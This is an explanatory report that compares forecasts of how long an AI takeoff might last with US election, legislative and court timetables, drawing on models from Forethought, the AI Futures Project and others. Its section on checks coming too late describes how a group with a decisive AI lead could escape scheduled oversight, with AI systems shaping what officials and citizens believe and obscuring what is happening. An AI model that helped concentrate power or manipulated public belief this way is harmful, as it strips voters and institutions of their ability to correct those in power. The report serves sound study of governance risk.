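# AI takeoff durations compared with election, legislative and court cycles

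## What is being compared, and why does the calendar matter?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen and how long it would last. Democratic institutions follow timetables set long before AI research existed. The American timetable matters most, because the leading AI laboratories are in the United States. Americans elect a president every four years and a House of Representatives every two. Congress can spend months or years on a contested bill, and a lawsuit can take longer still. Voters, legislators and judges would therefore have many chances to respond to a takeoff that lasted ten years, but they may have none if it lasted four months.

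### How AI could speed up AI research

Companies improve AI by adding computing power and by improving software, which includes algorithms that learn more from the same computation, better training data, and better ways to use a trained model. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of improving software, and the number of people who do this work grows slowly.

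*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of human research effort at about 4 percent a year. It estimates that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, would grow about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. That figure multiplies two yearly trends: the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold, and models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does a small share of the research, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

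Some of those AI researchers would work on AI itself. They would find more efficient algorithms, making the next generation of AI researchers smarter or cheaper to copy, and that generation would find further improvements. If this loop accelerates, the result is a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress from better algorithms and data, without more chips.

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, and continues to do so over many doublings. If the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but the successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows down. In terms of r, the returns to research effort, self-improving software speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought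 the chance of an accelerating loop was roughly even, because doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance in various kinds of software. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from research done by people rather than by AI.

### When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Most public forecasts estimate when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, collected several of these forecasts in early 2026. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years.

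None of these dates implies a duration. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a person can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect a gradual takeoff afterwards. A takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted eight years would span four congressional elections, two of them in presidential years. One that began in 2045 and lasted four months would include no regular federal election. The duration determines how many elections fall within a takeoff, while the starting date determines which ones they are and who holds office when it begins.

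The best-known classification of takeoff durations comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in virtually every field. Sarma and colleagues report that a slow takeoff in this classification lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The extremes need little analysis because no parliament can debate and pass a law in minutes, while a country could rewrite its constitution over several decades. The calendar matters in the moderate range, which includes both a two-month takeoff and an eight-year one.

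Definitions of takeoff also start at different points. A company might automate AI research before its systems match people at everything else, so measuring from automated research can give a longer takeoff than Bostrom's definition would for the same events. The word "slow" can also mislead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used it in 2018 for a world in which economic output doubles over four years, the length of one presidential term, before it ever doubles in one year.

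Sarma and colleagues set out three expectations about the speed of capability gains:

- Companies release each improvement, and the public sees its effects before the next large advance. The climb from human-level to substantially superhuman AI takes years.
- AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before much reaches the market.
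- Shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight hold progress back, so that a decade or more separates fully automated research from superintelligence.

Secrecy makes the middle case worse for a democracy than its length alone suggests. Legislators cannot respond to an advance until they hear of it, and part of a short takeoff could pass before then.

### Why democracies keep to a timetable

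The political scientist Juan Linz, in "Democracy's Time Constraints" (1998), called democracy government *pro tempore*, or government for a limited time. Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on time and democracy, place Linz at the head of research on how periods, cycles and deadlines limit power. A government that must face the voters by a known date cannot put off their judgement indefinitely, and the losing side has a reason to accept defeat because it knows when it can try again. According to the ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, an electoral calendar also limits power by confining certain events to certain dates, and it lets others hold parties and officials to account when they miss a deadline.

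Voters who change their minds a month after an election have to wait for the next one. Until then they depend on legislators and judges, who are also slow, but for different reasons.

Legislatures are slow partly by design. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman explains that liberal writers since Montesquieu have justified the authority of legislatures by their deliberation, in which representatives with many different opinions argue at length before they bind everyone else. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", though he wanted a president to be capable of secrecy and quick action. Scheuerman accepts that a legislature can hurry, but it then risks giving up the deliberation that justifies its authority.

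When the rest of society speeds up, demand for quick decisions rises, and power drifts towards the executive because it is the branch best equipped to make them. Scheuerman had in mind the acceleration brought by railways, telegraphs, computers and commercial competition. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), he applied the same reasoning to the balance between a fast executive and more deliberate legislatures and courts. *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) likens that balance to finely tuned clockwork, which social acceleration upsets. The drift towards the executive is more a plausible mechanism than a measured effect. Scheuerman wrote in 2002 that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration enlarges executive power.

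### The argument that checks would come too late

An AI takeoff would be a far sharper acceleration than any Scheuerman described. To illustrate, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

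A tenfold speedup in technological change would matter because people would not think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. At that pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth of technological change. If every historical process sped up equally, the same events would simply arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms normally last years and that replacing a leader can take months to years. Whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may therefore stay in charge through the most important decisions.

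In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues that elections might continue, but very fast AI progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. The first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. She writes that existing checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labour and where capabilities are much more evenly distributed.

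Together these claims form an argument that can be tested against a calendar. Checks on power evolved among people who worked, argued and organised at human speed. A takeoff could give a company, a faction or a government a decisive advantage in AI. If the group gains that advantage between one scheduled opportunity for correction and the next, it faces no scheduled check during its rise. By the next opportunity, the group may be strong enough to ignore or shape the result, and the point of no return, after which human institutions can no longer change the outcome, may already have passed.

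The argument depends on a short takeoff, but its proponents also describe longer ones. A century of technological progress in a decade would be overwhelming, yet a decade contains five congressional elections. Elections would come too late only if the decisive part of the change took up a small fraction of those ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible because most of the growth could happen in a brief stretch, but that possibility is much weaker support than an estimated duration would be.

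A longer takeoff would include more elections, but wouldn't guarantee that they work. In Hadshar's illustration, a fictional company automates AI research in 2029, and by 2035 a handful of executives steer national policy. Three federal elections fall between those years. They don't help, because AI systems controlled by the executives shape what officials and citizens believe, and because the government has come to depend on AI companies for its revenue. Hadshar also stresses that large undertakings now need many willing people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak). A leader with an AI workforce no longer needs their consent, however long the takeoff lasts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described societies losing the ability to understand what is going on, because of the pace of change or deliberate obfuscation.

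### Acting early, or outside the timetable

Institutions can act before their next scheduled date. Hadshar concedes that the ordinary regulatory response might be enough in countries with institutions like those of the United States. Voters, journalists and civil society hold power now, and they will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

Legislators can also act before a takeoff begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. They also discuss mandatory safety testing before release, which could slow the fastest phase, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement to work. Their best argument for acting quickly is that the likely winners will resist limits on power once people can see who stands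 to gain. Today, almost everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to seize the government.

The opportunity for early action is greatest when the evidence is weakest. A legislature would have to impose costs now to guard against a feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves gave about even odds. A trigger point eases this difficulty by tying the costs to an event, but someone has to observe the event. Sarma and colleagues suggest the same 50 percent mark as a signal for revising government plans, but they note that the most informative data on AI's share of AI research belong to the laboratories.

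Governments can also act between scheduled dates, through executive orders, emergency sittings and urgent court rulings. Scheuerman's worry applies here, because the quickest of these tools belong to the executive, and a president with exclusive control of advanced AI could hold the concentrated power that needs a check. Hadshar sees the same trade-off in closer government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official.

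### Dates, processes and deadlines

"The calendar" covers several kinds of time limit, and a takeoff interacts with each differently. Barbehön and Gebhardt report that the political scientist Elizabeth Cohen divides the boundaries that law draws in time into single fixed dates, countdowns such as statutes of limitation, and recurring dates such as a ten-yearly census. Bills and lawsuits mostly lack such a boundary, so a comparison with takeoffs needs a fourth category for processes with no set end date.

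United States law sets election dates years ahead, and neither public alarm nor a crisis in an AI laboratory brings them forward. An election is an example of a scheduled opportunity, which is a date fixed in advance on which voters, legislators or judges can change who holds power or what those in power may do. A few weeks' difference in when a takeoff starts can determine whether such a date falls within it.

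A bill or a lawsuit has a typical length but can begin on any day. The relevant measure is therefore response time, from public knowledge of a problem to a binding change taking effect, rather than whether the process "falls within" a takeoff. Average response times can mislead because most bills never pass, and a legislature that takes years over an ordinary reform may pass an emergency measure in days. The fastest relevant case matters as much as the usual one.

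When government funding runs out on a known date, legislators must act or accept the consequences, so a member with a demand about AI can attach it to a bill that the others need to pass. This leverage is useful only to people who already know what they want. If the takeoff is happening in a private company, the deadline also puts pressure on the wrong party, because a funding lapse closes public agencies, possibly including those that oversee AI, while a privately funded laboratory can keep working.

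## How long would a software-driven takeoff last?

Nobody has observed a software intelligence explosion, so every estimate of its length comes from a model. Forecasters start from the rate at which AI software has improved so far, guess how much faster automated researchers would improve it, and work out how those gains would feed back into further research. Their central estimates mostly fall between several months and three years, but they also give substantial probability to much longer takeoffs. They also use different events to mark the start and end of a takeoff.

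### A loop that runs on software alone

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes the loop in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts its model when an AI company deploys systems that can do all of its AI research. Forethought assumes, for illustration, that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which immediately multiplies its research labour by 900.

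The company's stock of chips then stays the same, so all further progress comes from the software loop. Nobody pauses the loop to understand the results, test them for safety or assess legal risks.

The model measures progress in doublings of software, where one doubling helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Forethought estimates that software has recently doubled every three months, a figure that involves some judgement. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortened this to six months to include improvements made after training, then halved that to three months because a more capable AI researcher is more useful than an extra copy of the old one.

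After each doubling, a formula gives the time that the next one will take:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles when total past research effort doubles. If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and each doubling of software takes the same amount of time. The other parameter, p, measures how much a sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress. It also sets how strongly the doublings shorten when r is above 1 or lengthen when r is below 1. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips.

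Acceleration cannot continue forever, since software must have some maximum efficiency. The model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so r reaches zero at the limit. With a starting r of 1.2, progress speeds up for the first sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit, then slows.

### One run through the model

Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional chips. Once the stock of chips stops growing, software has to supply all of the progress, so three years of AI progress at the recent rate requires six years' worth of software progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings.

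If automation speeds up software progress eightfold, a doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months. Without further acceleration, the 24 doublings take nine months. Ten years of total progress require 80 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the same pace.

Values of r above or below 1 change these times considerably. The table applies the formula to the same 24 doublings, with p at 0.3 and r held constant for simplicity.

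| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time if the initial speed-up is 2 | Time if it is 8 | Time if it is 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 23 years | 5.6 years | 17 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3 years | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 25 months | 6 months | 7 weeks |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 12 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |

All of these times would be longer if r fell as software neared its limit. In the slowest case, the explosion gradually dies out, and the last doubling alone takes three years. The model leaves out the additional chips a real company would buy long before then.

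The table also shows that, in this model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the length of the whole explosion. Two forecasters who agree on r but differ fourfold on the initial speed-up could therefore expect very different takeoffs, one spanning two Christmases and the other fitting between two sessions of a legislature.

### Where the numbers come from

No company has automated all of its research, so Forethought estimated the initial speed-up indirectly. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much a workforce of this size and speed would accelerate AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated separate gains, such as fewer bugs and more small-scale experiments, the combined software speed-up was 28 times. A simple economic model of research gave a speed-up of 15 times.

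Forethought settled on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easiest improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for later systems to find.

Forethought's estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and then to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then lowered the estimate to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because improvements would get harder to find by about 2030.

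The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, but each is uncertain, and a 20 percent error in any multiplier could push the median estimate of r below 1. Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. A separate estimate that counted only reductions in the cost of running AI put r between 1 and 2.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative number. Forethought measures it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers would take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of two to six.

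Human learning itself leaves room for improvement. People die before they can use their brains' full capacity, spend much of their lives on matters unrelated to their profession, and coordinate through slow and imprecise language. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for such reasons, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical of a software intelligence explosion and doubt that one would last for more than one order of magnitude.

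### What the simulations gave

Forethought ran many simulations, drawing the parameters for each at random from these ranges, and counted how often several years' worth of progress happened in a short period.

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% |
| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% |

Forethought recommends rounding these results to about 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent, and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It is more confident in the broad finding that progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but that reaching thirty times would require a major change in how AI works.

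In its simulations, Forethought considers the initial speed-up equally likely to be a factor of 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, or 16 to 32. At a constant pace, a sixfold speed-up would deliver three years of progress in one, and the chance of at least that much is about 60 percent, close to the full model's result. Achieving the same progress within four months at a constant pace would require an 18-fold speed-up, which has only about a 20 percent chance, half of what the full model gives. The one-year result therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, while the four-month result depends much more on later acceleration.

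Adding training time for each new generation of AI to the model barely changed the percentages, because the company could use some of its software gains to train faster. In a version that introduced automation gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress within a single year rose to 32 percent, probably because that version also used higher returns and a more distant limit.

AI advanced from GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, to the first version of ChatGPT in three years. Another three years led to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Forethought expects that a similar advance, starting from AI that matches leading human researchers, would produce systems well above human level in many fields.

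The paper illustrates a larger advance with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress, or a million-fold increase in effective compute, might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but the model only estimates how much progress fits into a year, so readers have to judge how much would amount to superintelligence.

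### A stronger acceleration from a slower start

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked how soon AI progress could reach ten times its current pace. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use A for the quality of AI software, E for the amount of effective research labour, and this equation for progress:

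improvement in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

In this equation λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

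Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these quantities from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the results across subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

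A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which the calculation rounds up to nine. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings then add up as follows:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At the end of that period, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

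The first three doublings take more than ten of the 17 months and leave progress only a little over twice as fast as it is now. The ninth takes two weeks. A legislature that waited for an unmistakable change of pace could lose more than half of the available time.

Taken literally, the same series would reach infinite progress before the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their equation stops holding at such extremes, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

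An estimate of r alone does not determine how long a takeoff would last. Chan and colleagues' average r is close to Forethought's median, but they ignore possible shortages of computing power and data, so each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the last. In Forethought's median case, the reduction starts at about 3 percent. However, Chan and colleagues start at today's pace, while Forethought starts with an eightfold jump. If Chan and colleagues' calculation also included that jump, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

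The historical evidence also leaves considerable doubt about r. Ho and Whitfill gave a 90 percent credible interval for each subfield, a range they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Two of the intervals, about 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values below 1, at which an explosion would fade. The third, from 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could distort the estimates in either direction. The data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from additional chips. In that case, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Most estimates omit improvements made after training, and including them would make r higher. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have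 tested such growth equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

A company could automate its programming well before it automated the rest of its research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this earlier period and also lets the supply of chips grow. Its simulations pass through three stages:

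- Automating coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. It determines when a takeoff begins rather than how long it lasts.
- Automating research taste. Research taste means skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research and makes human researchers unnecessary.
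- Self-improvement after full automation. AI continues past a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may go on to superintelligence.

The project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

The model concentrates on taste because faster programming eventually stops helping. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that a company with unlimited coding labour would still have to wait for its experiments to run. He recalled that the model gave such a company a speed-up of perhaps 15 times. A researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from each experiment, using the same chips.

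Suppose software becomes ten times more efficient. The resulting AI has better taste, which multiplies the company's research effort by some factor. The next tenfold gain is harder to find, and the company must multiply its accumulated research effort by a second factor to reach it. If the first factor is larger than the second, taste alone can sustain an explosion, with each advance coming sooner than the last. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

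Neither quantity has been measured directly. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the forecasters combined surveys about the difference between a company's best and median researchers with data on how quickly AI passed through the human range in other skills. They estimated how hard improvements are to find by fitting the model to past progress.

With Lifland's median parameters, better research taste alone doesn't produce an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. In the rest, AI can still reach superintelligence, but it usually needs more chips, and the takeoff takes longer.

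In December 2025 the simulations gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within one year, and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast. He raised the three-year figure more because of his judgement about factors the model omits. He thought that automating chip design, chip production and the wider economy would speed up many of the slower takeoffs. The model also omits the possibility that companies would switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

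In the AXRP interview, which he recorded before a further revision in August 2026, Lifland gave the same view as a median of about two years from an AC to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten years or more. His median from an AC to a TED-AI was about 1.25 years.

Lifland's median takeoff duration was less than half the three years between his median dates for an AC (about 2032) and a TED-AI (about 2035). The gap between the dates is longer because a minority of very slow takeoffs makes the median date for a TED-AI later, even though a typical takeoff is short. Estimating durations by subtracting published dates may therefore overstate how many elections the forecasters expect during a takeoff.

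### The revision of August 2026

An improved algorithm does not help an AI system until developers apply it, which often means training a new model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the AI Futures Model to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly. This made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

Forethought's simpler allowance for training had made almost no difference a year earlier, so the effect depends on how a model represents training. The revision also included a smaller change in the opposite direction, because Lifland now expected research taste to improve faster than he had assumed, based on a forthcoming evaluation.

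Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, adjusted both ends of his distribution for the time from an AC to a TED-AI. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of cases, because real research may contain sequential steps that an idealised model misses. He also set a maximum to represent the automation of hardware research. He chose it at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, so three quarters of his simulations reach a TED-AI within a decade.

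The update clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This assumption makes them useful for a comparison with political timetables, because they estimate how much time a government would have if it had not yet acted, but not as predictions of what a well-governed country would experience.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known short takeoff appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) was slightly slower, with a median of about one year from automated coding to superintelligence.

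They measure takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an AC. A company with this AI could run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI help or additional computing power. They then divided that time by the speed-up from AI, letting the speed-up rise from one milestone to the next.

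| Step | Research time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The superintelligent AI researcher in the table is vastly better than the best human at AI research, but not necessarily at everything else. The forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that the first step would take no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

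The method is easy to follow, but it needs numbers that nobody knows how to measure. Little evidence supports the estimate that unaided people would take 95 years to complete the last step, and the forecasters' own 80 percent interval for that step ran from 2.4 to a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, which included takeoffs of three months and of more than seventy years. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was the difficulty of asking anyone about these human-only times.

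Later work made the one-year takeoff look less typical but still possible. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave a 38 percent chance that takeoff would be at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. Forethought had earlier estimated about 20 percent, based on a rough comparison with its own model.

Events also ran behind the scenario at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the depicted takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, and in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

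### Which intervals the estimates cover

The durations above have different start and end points. Durations measured from an AC include the time needed to automate the rest of AI research. Forethought and Chan and colleagues leave that time out because their calculations start when AI already does all the research. Forecasts that end at a TED-AI omit the further progress to superintelligence, which adds most of a year to Lifland's median. Chan and colleagues stop when progress reaches a certain speed, whatever AI can do by then.

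In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson modeled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model's median estimate was three years. Much of that time would pass before what other forecasters call a takeoff, so it would be a mistake to add this estimate to theirs or average them.

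The forecasts also come from a small group of people. Davidson worked on the Open Philanthropy report, the Forethought model and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Lifland worked on every forecast from the AI Futures Project. Agreement among the forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lifland's interval from an AC to superintelligence comes closest to covering a whole takeoff.

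| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI does all AI research, with 30 fast copies for each human researcher | No fixed ability; counts years of progress at the recent rate | Three years of progress: about 60% within one year, 40% within four months. Ten years: about 20% and 10% |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research, at today's pace of progress | Progress is ten times as fast as today | About 17 months, if r stays constant and no bottleneck appears |
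| AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecast of December 2025 | AC | Superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three years |
| AXRP, interview with Lifland | AC | TED-AI | Median of about 1.25 years |
| AXRP, interview with Lifland | AC | Superintelligence | Median of two years, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten or more |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder, in March 2027 | Superintelligence | Median of about one year; nine months in the AI 2027 story |
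| Open Philanthropy | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Median of three years, mostly before a takeoff in the other sources' sense |

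## What could stretch a takeoff from months into years?

A takeoff could stretch from months into years because improvements get harder to find, experiments need chips, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take a fixed amount of time. The shortest forecasts assume that these frictions will slow progress little once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues think AI could plausibly overcome all of them, but they describe the evidence as mixed and partly indirect.

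Some frictions would delay the start of a takeoff, while others would lengthen the takeoff itself. If a friction prevents a takeoff, there is no duration to compare with election, legislative or court cycles. But a friction can stop a software intelligence explosion without stopping the takeoff, because companies would keep buying chips and AI would keep improving, though more slowly.

### Diminishing returns

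Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, range from below 1 to above 1, and they apply to a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the self-improvement loop is now, while people still do much of the work.

AI's ability is measured here in points on an index compiled by Epoch AI. Past data suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling effort seems to produce about one doubling of efficiency. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points double research effort, or about 15 percent more research productivity per point.

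Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that the real figure has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They call the calculation very rough.

Diminishing returns are currently delaying the start of a takeoff, and they could also lengthen one. If r turned out to be below 1 after full automation, the acceleration would fade, but not immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that even as the acceleration faded, AI could keep improving at about today's overall pace for a year or so on a fixed stock of chips. After that, further progress would depend mostly on new chips.

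### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models. A company with millions of automated researchers might not have enough chips to test what they come up with. How much this would slow a takeoff depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

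Suppose the standard formula gives labour and compute equal weight, and a company increases its research labour 100-fold without buying any chips. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2, the company's total research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, total effort almost doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it further than double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is above 1, self-improving software makes an explosion possible whenever r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

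To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-years. Wages rose over this period while computing power got much cheaper. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this in two ways:

- **Raw compute.** The first version counts all the computing power that a company uses for research. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.
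- **Frontier experiments.** The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so experiments may have to grow along with the models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

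The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper per unit, while the largest models grew so quickly that a single frontier experiment got more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell, which suggests they were using it in place of labour. But they also spent a growing share on experiments as the price of each one rose, which suggests they could not do without them.

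The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

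The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

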